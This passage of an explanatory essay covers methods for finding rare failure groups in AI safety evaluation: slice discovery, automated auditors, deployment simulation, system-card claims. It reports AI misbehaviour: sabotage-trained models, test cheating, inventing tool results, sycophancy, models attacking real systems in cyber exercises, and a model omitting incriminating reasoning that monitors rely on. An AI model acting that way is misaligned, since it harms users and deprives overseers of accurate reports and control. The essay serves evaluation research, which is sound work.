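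A group that fails every time is easier to recognise, but only if there aren't too many other groups. With 19 ordinary groups and one that always fails, the spread between groups is so large that s falls to about 1, and the model estimates the bad group's failure rate at 96%. With 499 ordinary groups, the single exception affects the estimated spread much less, and the model estimates its failure rate at only 52%, even if it failed 26 times out of 26. Statisticians can reduce this effect by assuming a distribution that allows for occasional extreme groups, but they have to think of doing so before relying on the result.

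Multilevel models are designed to keep errors small on average across all groups. This suits rankings of schools or hospitals, where overestimates and underestimates may be about equally harmful. It suits safety evaluations less well, because underestimating the risk in the one dangerous group can do far more harm than a false alarm. Evaluators who use a multilevel model should therefore publish the raw counts beside its estimates and collect new samples from any group that looks bad on either measure.

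Pooling can also leave a group out altogether. Vaid combined the experiments with a multilevel model and, as a check, with a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate comparisons. Seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 in the multilevel model and by 63 in the meta-analysis. As planned, the meta-analysis dropped every combination of experiment and AI model with no cheating. This excluded Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated, so the figure of 63 applies only to models that cheated at least once.

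## Methods for finding failing groups that nobody has labelled

Comparing known groups doesn't help when a model does badly on a group that nobody has listed. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In hidden stratification, one label in a dataset covers several distinct kinds of case, and a good average for the label hides poor results on one of them. The researchers found performance gaps of up to 20% on medically important subsets of X-rays.

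A clear example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one, was 0.87 (guessing gives 0.5). But 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for the ones without a drain. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the model was worse at finding the people who most needed a diagnosis.

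### Finer labels, error audits and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding unlabelled groups on which a model fails. One was schema completion, in which a specialist lists finer categories in advance and labels the test images with them. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. The model caught 98.1% overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. Schema completion takes a lot of labelling work and finds only the groups the specialist thinks of.

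In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist discovered the chest drain problem this way, after noticing how many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. The method doesn't require a list of groups beforehand, but the person has to spot the pattern, which is harder for a rare group because it produces few mistakes.

Clustering automates the first step of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the model's features, the numbers it computes just before its answer, and grouped images with similar features into two to five clusters. They then compared clusters with very different error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A doctor looking through both clusters would probably have noticed the difference. On a set of bone X-rays, the method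 failed to separate images of metal implants from images of worn joints, even though the model did much better on the implants (AUC 0.98) than on the worn joints (0.76).

Clustering should work at least sometimes. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020; revised 2022) point out that a model's answer depends only on the features it extracts from an image. If two kinds of image had the same mix of features, the model would do equally well on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the features differ, and a clustering method may be able to detect that difference.

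GEORGE trains a model in the usual way, clusters its features within each labelled class, and then trains a second model to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. Ordinary clustering often missed small groups, which were frequently the ones with poor results, so GEORGE deliberately makes too many clusters and filters out the spurious ones. On four image tasks, the second model's error rate in the worst true group was 22% lower on average than the first model's. A comparable method given the true groups reduced it by 51%. The clusters were also partly useful for estimating the worst group's score. On average, the worst cluster's score was less than half as far from the true worst-group score as the overall score was.

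Hospitals often know which groups matter but have no record of who belongs to them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that estimates missing details, such as the patient's age band or the picture's quality, from the image itself and corrects the estimates with a small set of images whose details are known. When five training methods used these estimates on three datasets, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The feature with the largest gaps was age in one set of eye photographs and the lesion's position on the body in a set of skin images, so a list of groups from one field may be of little use in another. CAPRA also needs someone to name the features, so it would not have found the chest drains unless "drain" had been on the list.

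### Slice discovery in language models

Computer scientists call a group with an unusually high error rate an error slice, and the search for such groups slice discovery. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each input into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists.
2. Group the inputs by similarity and by whether the model got them wrong.
3. Have a person or a language model describe what the members of each group share.
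4. Test each description on fresh data.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this for language models, including writing new test questions. When the target model gets a question wrong, another model describes the error, and ProbeLLM turns the question and description into a single vector. It then clusters these vectors, so failures are grouped by type of error as well as by topic. A model describes each cluster using a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The pairs help it describe the limits of the problem.

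On the four models for which Huang and colleagues report this comparison, ProbeLLM found between 10 and 19 clusters of failures per model, while existing benchmarks gave between 2 and 6. Its search keeps a tree of questions and chooses which branch to extend by the score

score = failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has extended that branch, N is the number for the parent branch, and β sets how much the search favours the unfamiliar. Suppose β is 1 and N is 100. A branch with 40% failures in 50 tries scores 0.70, and a branch with 20% failures in 5 tries scores 1.16, so the search extends the second one. As the tries add up, the bonus for unfamiliarity shrinks and the search goes back to wherever failures are common.

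This makes the search efficient, but its error rates don't measure how often a model fails overall. Llama 3.1 8B got 90% of the questions wrong when ProbeLLM started from a programming benchmark, and that figure mostly reflects where ProbeLLM searched.

How similarity is defined also matters. *FailureScope* (2026) clusters 1,253 hard tasks and reports that knowing which of 18 models fail a task is more useful for organising failures than the task's text.

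A small number of human labels can also help a lot, at least for some groups. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which a program picks the examples it is least sure about and asks a person whether they belong to the group. The tests used online comments and the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", the best detector reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. A simpler detector needed a few hundred labels for groups with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, but with fewer than 1,000 labels it barely improved on some groups based on readers' reactions.

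### Testing the descriptions

A description of a cluster is only a hypothesis, and when there are many candidates, the largest gap is partly due to chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) therefore splits the test data in two. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. On one half of the data, it compares the error rates of questions with and without each property, and shuffles the yes/no labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. It then tests the properties that stand out on the other half, where the gap must reappear in the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

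The first test of JANUS used a difficulty that the researchers had planted. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about tables and got 64% right. It was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS found this pattern by searching half of the questions. The gap in error rates was 67 points in that half and 48 points in the other, which shows that even a real effect can look much larger in the data used to find it.

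JANUS confirmed none of 48 candidate properties on samples from two public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks contain no failing groups, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of those sizes, JANUS needed a true gap of about 36 to 47 points to confirm it 80% of the time. It confirmed a 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. Standard statistical tests did no better on the benchmarks, so the lack of confirmed properties is more likely due to the small samples than to anything specific to JANUS.

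Another way to check a discovery method is to hide the labels of groups on which a model is known to fail and see whether the method recovers them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, using several older models on school mathematics and health questions. They had a language model score how well each generated description matched the real group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). One established clustering method averaged 3.25 at best, and descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important. Simply showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored closer to 4.

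The groups in that experiment were easy to find because the models got at least a third of the questions in them wrong. That is a far higher error rate than we would expect for a severe failure in a system close to release.

### When there are no errors to cluster

All of these methods need mistakes to work from. If a model makes none on a test, the inputs can still be clustered, but every cluster has a failure rate of zero. Stringham and colleagues note that a failure pattern missing from the data can't be discovered later. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) adds that a model may fit its training data almost perfectly. The few mistakes left there are little guide to how it will do on new inputs, so the search needs separate data.

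Evaluators can replace pass or fail with a graded score. Suppose a test has 26 prompts in each of 20 languages, and the system has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt in one language and a 0.001% chance on every other prompt. If evaluators ask each prompt once, they have about a 77% chance of seeing no failures, and a list of passes doesn't show which language is worse. If they instead estimate each prompt's failure probability by sampling, as Angell and colleagues did, the estimates for that language will be about a thousand times higher than for the others, even if the system never failed in the original test.

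In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compare two models using a graded score, the probability each model gives to a word in its context, so nothing has to be marked right or wrong. They recorded these probabilities for about 80 million words of ordinary text. For each word, they appended the two probabilities to a vector of 768 numbers describing the word and its context, and weighted them heavily so that they would affect the clustering. A small neural network then broke the vectors down into 3,000 recurring features, and the researchers kept those on which the two models clearly differed. The method found differences even between models with nearly identical average scores, for example in how well they predicted particular kinds of formatting.

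The models were older, and predicting words is very different from dangerous behaviour. The same approach could use failure probabilities instead, but like the straight-line forecast, it would still need at least a few inputs from the failing group.

### Auditors that write their own scenarios

The other response is to generate new inputs. An automated auditor is a language model that invents a situation, plays the user and any tools, and tries to elicit a behaviour from the model under test. Another model then judges the transcript. Anthropic released one, Petri, in October 2025 for open-ended exploration. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and better defences against models that recognise a test.

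*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for studying one behaviour in depth. The user describes the behaviour, and an agent works out what it would look like in practice. The agent then invents scenarios, acts them out with the target model, and passes the transcripts to a judge, which scores each one from 1 to 10. Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, but evaluators can also use the average score, which can reveal mild cases when no transcript reaches 7.

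Gupta and colleagues ran positive controls to check that Bloom would notice a behaviour. They instructed models to show ten quirks, such as flattery, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten quirky models from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding check, in which a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

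#### More reach, less knowledge of frequency

Auditors can reach situations that a fixed list of prompts would rarely include, such as a long task with tools in which an opportunity to cheat appears halfway through. But nobody knows how often such situations occur in use, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true prevalence of a behaviour is generally unknown. The rate Bloom reports is the share of scenarios in which the behaviour appeared, and an AI wrote those scenarios to elicit it.

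The same caution applies to *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind's auditor, which found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated runs with Gemini models. All 17 scenarios gave the model an incentive for sabotage, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. It could in principle also be higher, if real work contains temptations the scenarios left out. Importance sampling can't correct the figure, because evaluators have no good way to estimate how likely a scenario with an invented office and colleagues is to arise in real use.

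Comparing a scenario with a matched control isolates the effect of a provocation, but it doesn't show how often such provocations will occur. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes an auditor that designs multiplayer games to provoke behaviours such as deception and sabotage. Models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2% of episodes on average. In games that had a matched version without the provocation, the provocation raised attempts by only 10.9% on average, so the games themselves must account for much of the 45.2%.

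The choice of auditor also affects the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor extra material and measured how much the target model appeared to cheat on coding tasks, on a scale of 1 to 10. The score for one pairing of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on. The score for another rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor had transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark. Most of the increase from transcripts also appeared when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract, which suggests that it needed a better idea of what to look for. The transcripts had no such effect when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently, and neither kind of material consistently changed the scores for flattery or compliance with harmful requests.

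A score of 1.3 could therefore come from a model that seldom cheats or from an auditor that tested the wrong scenarios. The auditor's tendencies also determine which groups get tested. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for Bloom, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. Starting from a real transcript leaves less for the auditor to invent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue one over several turns, which makes the scenario more realistic, although the auditor still chooses what happens next.

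### Too many groups to check

Even if evaluators had a perfect record of every input's features, they could not examine every group. Suppose each prompt has d yes/no features, such as whether it is in English or mentions a medicine. A simple rule defining a group can require "yes" on a feature, require "no", or ignore it, which gives 3^d possible rules. Ten features give 59,049 rules, 20 give about 3.5 billion, and 50 give about 7 × 10^23.

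Checking one feature at a time can miss a failing group defined by a combination of features. A system might fail on 2% of medical questions in Hindi and 2% of financial questions in Tamil, but never on medical questions in Tamil or financial questions in Hindi. If the four kinds of question are equally common, the failure rate is 1% for each language and each topic, so comparing the languages or the topics shows no gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use a similar example, with race and sex, to argue for auditing combinations of features.

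An audit also has to limit what counts as a group. The prompts on which a system fails are themselves a group, with a failure rate of 100%, so any system that ever fails would not pass an audit of all possible groups. Kearns and colleagues consider only groups defined by a rule from a chosen collection, and weight each group's gap by its size.

With those limits, the amount of data needed grows surprisingly slowly. Let G be the number of groups, and suppose evaluators want to estimate, for every group, the share of all prompts that belong to it and fail. A standard bound says that all the estimates will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of random prompts is at least

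n = ln(2G/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, 20 groups need about 33,000 prompts, and 3.5 billion groups need about 128,000. Small groups are again the weakness, because one such as System B's neglected language could fail every time and stay well within the permitted error.

Computing time is the more serious obstacle. At a billion groups a second, checking every rule on 50 features would take more than 20 million years. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group with a large gap is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a machine learning problem in which a program has to find a rule that predicts slightly better than chance in data that no rule fits perfectly. No known algorithm solves this problem quickly in every case, even for simple rules. Ordinary learning methods often do well in practice, and an auditor can use fresh prompts to check any group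 they find. But if they find none, a failing group may still exist.

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) shows how to build a predictor that is calibrated for many overlapping groups at once. In safety testing, it would predict each prompt's chance of failure. Among the prompts it rates at 1%, about 1% should fail, both overall and within every sufficiently large group in the collection. The method searches for a group in which the predictions are too high or too low, corrects them for that group, and repeats until it finds no more. The amount of data it needs again grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but each search runs into the same computational problem that Kearns and colleagues describe.

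Both guarantees cover only groups that the chosen rules can pick out, and training can make a behaviour depend on a cue that no tester would think to include in those rules.

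## Observation of deployed systems

Real use brings prompts and situations that no tester would have listed. Before releasing a new model, companies can run it on recorded conversations that people had with an old one. After the release, they can check records of what the new model did.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation:

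1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Discard the current model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast.
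5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the categories concern harmful content, such as hate, sexual material and unsafe replies about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

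A random sample of real messages can reveal a group of prompts on which a system fails, even if nobody has identified that group beforehand. System B's neglected language makes up 0.2% of prompts, so about 400 of 200,000 sampled conversations would be in that language, and all 400 new replies would be failures. A grader would still have to recognise those failures in a language it might handle badly.

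Replayed conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than ordinary tests do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of ordinary tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made their forecasts for two earlier releases retrospectively.

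One comparison was between the simulation and OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had caused failures before. It covered nine content categories over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times (92%), and the hard prompts did so 7 times (54%).

Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremism. The unsafe rate on the extremism prompts was 0.0% for every model, even though the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, so the test predicted no change each time. But the real rate rose nearly sixfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

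The 92% is less useful to a developer than it looks, because before a release the developer has only the forecast and can't know which rates will change a lot. According to the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation gave the right direction in 20 and the hard prompts gave it in 16.

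Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates over 60 pairs of category and release. That figure mostly reflects the difference between common and rare kinds of misbehaviour, which past rates also capture. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

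In the registered test against that assumption, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score (p = 0.66). The p-value was 0.20 before Williams and colleagues corrected one of GPT-5.2's rates, which they had miscopied in a way that favoured their method. This result gives no support to the claim that the simulation is better overall, though it doesn't prove that the two forecasts are equally good.

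The table shows some of the successes and failures, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
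| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the best evidence for the method. The rate of false statements about tools tripled, and the simulation forecast almost exactly that increase. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a web search. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

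To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay the openings of its own real conversations. Large errors remained, so most of them came from differences between the simulated and real setups rather than changes in what users asked. They suspect the software that generated the replies, which OpenAI has since changed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for later versions, but readers of the original forecasts could not have known which one was wrong by a factor of 21.

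For a typical category, the rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during that time.

### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's detection floor at one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues sampled roughly 200,000 messages from each earlier deployment. In a sample of that size, a behaviour at the floor rate appears once on average and not at all 37% of the time. At ChatGPT's reported volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, it would happen about 12,500 times a day.

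For misbehaviour that has no grader yet, the lowest detectable rate is higher. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of one in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and would appear fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

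The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. Its stated bound on how common an undetected behaviour could be assumes that the auditor never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence for this assumption is thin, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated conversations showed that the method would have caught it before release.

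OpenAI acknowledges that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. To estimate the rates of such rare failures, evaluators would need to extrapolate linearly from near misses or use stratified sampling weighted towards risky conversations. OpenAI has also announced LASER, a sampling method that uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth evaluating.

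### Traffic that the sample leaves out

The floor applies only to the kinds of conversation in the sample, and the main study left out a good deal:

- conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons
- temporary chats
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- the programming interface (API), through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products
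- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- OpenAI's own employees

Any of these kinds of use could include a group of cases where the model fails. Developers who use the API write their own instructions for the model, connect it to their own tools and may have nobody reading the replies. An attached file can contain hidden instructions or be far longer than an ordinary message. People who choose a temporary chat or keep their data out of training may be more likely to ask about things they want to keep private, including things they shouldn't be doing.

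Suppose API use makes up a tenth of all replies, and the model fails there once in 1,000 replies and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate would be one in 10,000, 20 times the detection floor, but the simulation would show no failures because it doesn't cover API use. Extending the result to the API would require a linking assumption.

No published evidence shows that the excluded traffic is worse, and it could be safer, since much business use is presumably routine. Williams and colleagues say only that their estimates are most representative of the conversations that passed their filters. They also average their results over those conversations and give no breakdown by language or kind of user, so the cases behind a rate of 35 per 100,000 could be spread evenly across groups or concentrated in one.

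The sampled conversations all predate the more capable model, so they also leave out future users and the new tasks people will bring to it. OpenAI can reduce this problem by using the most recent data, but a new tool or product can suddenly change what people ask.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also study real use by giving a new version to a small share of its users. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and still released a version that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

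According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT-4o update did well on most of the company's pre-release tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. The release-blocking safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. A good average score on these tests was therefore almost no evidence about sycophancy.

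The trial with real users had a different weakness. It measured approval, which flattery can raise while doing harm. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed personal situations with chatbots. People who got sycophantic replies were less willing to patch things up after an argument, yet users rated those replies more highly and trusted the chatbots more. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

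OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Observation worked, after several days of exposure, because the sycophancy was common enough for many people to notice and OpenAI could undo the change.

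A simulation might have revealed the problem earlier if someone had written a grader for it. Even the 20 categories in the 2026 study don't include ordinary flattery. The closest categories cover replies that reinforce delusions or encourage emotional dependence.

### Small shares of a very large population

Those two dangers affect a small share of ChatGPT's users, but that is still a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show possible signs of crisis in a given week. Platformer multiplied those shares by the 800 million people then using ChatGPT weekly.

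| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. The message figure for suicide includes implicit signs, while the user figure counts only explicit ones.

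These figures describe people who may be in danger, not failures by ChatGPT, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. But they show how little failures with such people could lower an average score. If ChatGPT mishandled every message with signs of suicidal thinking and answered all the others perfectly, it would score 99.95% over all messages. A random test of 520 messages would have a 77% chance of containing none of the mishandled ones.

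OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, its new GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The failure rates, 9% and 23%, are much higher than in ordinary use because OpenAI picked cases that were likely to go wrong.

OpenAI estimates that the update cut undesired replies in real use by 65% in conversations about mental health emergencies or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. If so, such replies had been about three to five times as common in these conversations before the update. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't work out how many people received them before or after.

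### A test setting that nobody had tried

In 2026, accidents also revealed gaps in companies' tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. A model could have done well on ordinary exercises, where the signs agree or the task is solvable, without showing what it would do when the signs conflict and the task has no intended solution. The combination matters here, as it does for the questions that a system fails only for one topic in one language.

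Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise missing from the earlier tests. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Like other results from automated auditors, these figures are not estimates of failure rates in use, but they do suggest that the earlier tests missed a strong tendency rather than a very rare accident. Anthropic thinks that other gaps in the tests probably remain.

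### Graders and privacy filters

Real use produces far more text than people can read, so companies rely on automated graders, which carry the same risk of false alarms as in tests. About one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A grader that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. A stricter grader would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who need help. Human judgement isn't fully reliable either, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

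The deployment simulation used the same graders before and after the release. This makes the forecasts easy to check, but the "real rate" is only the rate that the graders found in real conversations. If the graders miss a kind of deception in both the simulation and real conversations, the forecast can still match the measured rate, but both will be too low.

Some graders also need the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model believed its statement was untrue. If a later model stopped writing down such doubts, its measured fabrication rate would fall even if it were no more honest.

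OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the graders judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and the system card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The improvement is probably real, though, because that finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra also did better on tests of its actions.

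Privacy rules limit observation in other ways. Williams and colleagues used conversations from which software had removed account identifiers and personal details. This protects users, but without identifiers, evaluators can't tell whether a hundred failures in different conversations affected a hundred people or one. Removing details such as age or location can also make it harder to see which groups a model serves badly.

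Outside auditors usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these chats were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate rates of common misbehaviour, at least for ChatGPT, but cannot closely check a company's figures.

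### Harms that observation finds too late

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after a few days, but a company can't take back help that someone has already used to make a weapon, or model weights that people have already downloaded. The company's records may not show the harm either, because a conversation log ends before the person acts on the advice.

A long record without a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, a billion tasks with no catastrophe put the rate below about three in a billion, which still allows for three catastrophes in the next billion tasks. Reducing that bound to a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the next billion tasks would take about 300 billion uneventful tasks, and the bound would hold only under the same conditions and with the same kinds of user. It would not cover an attacker who has just found a new method.

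Observation can still give early warning of a catastrophe, but only if milder failures come first, as the cybersecurity incidents may have done.

Simulation before release avoids some of this, because nobody receives the new replies. Simulating agents is harder because they act through tools, and letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to generate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook simulated runs for real ones 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

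Those runs came from OpenAI employees' coding work, as did the tasks in the later simulation of Astra. OpenAI treats the Astra result as evidence mainly about use inside the company, because outside users do different things. In a hacking test, Astra never attacked two planted targets, but these were specific services in unusually hard exercises, and OpenAI also warns that this result does not establish that the model would respect every limit in real use.

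## Reviews of safety reports and standards

People outside the AI companies learn about most of these tests from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish when they release a model. A card can be a hundred pages long, but the claim that determines which safeguards a model needs may be only one sentence. To judge that claim, readers need the numbers behind it and the developer's reasons for thinking those numbers show that the model lacks the capability.

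### Claims of absence in the 2026 cards

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind of misuse, Google describes the threat, compares the model with a critical capability level and reports on outside testing. Google's plainest statement that something is absent is about AI research: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." Google also reports that AI is automating some parts of that research while humans remain involved.

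The first finding is a kind of average across the whole process. If AI made half of the work a hundred times as fast and did not speed up the other half, the process would still take about half as long. Someone worried about a particular component, such as the design of training methods, would learn more from the second finding.

In the card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess each capability level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results the ratings depend on. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level" in cybersecurity, which implicitly claims that no earlier OpenAI model had reached it.

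In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", the higher of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Stating the uncertainty is more candid than giving only a verdict, but readers can't tell from the phrase whether it is nearer 5% or 40%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparison. It describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. Because the comparison is of overall capability, it is an inference from an average. Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly at hacking, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did, so the strength of the comparison depends on the evidence that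 Opus 5 is no more capable than Fable 5 in each area that matters. Anthropic also cites observations of Opus 5 itself.

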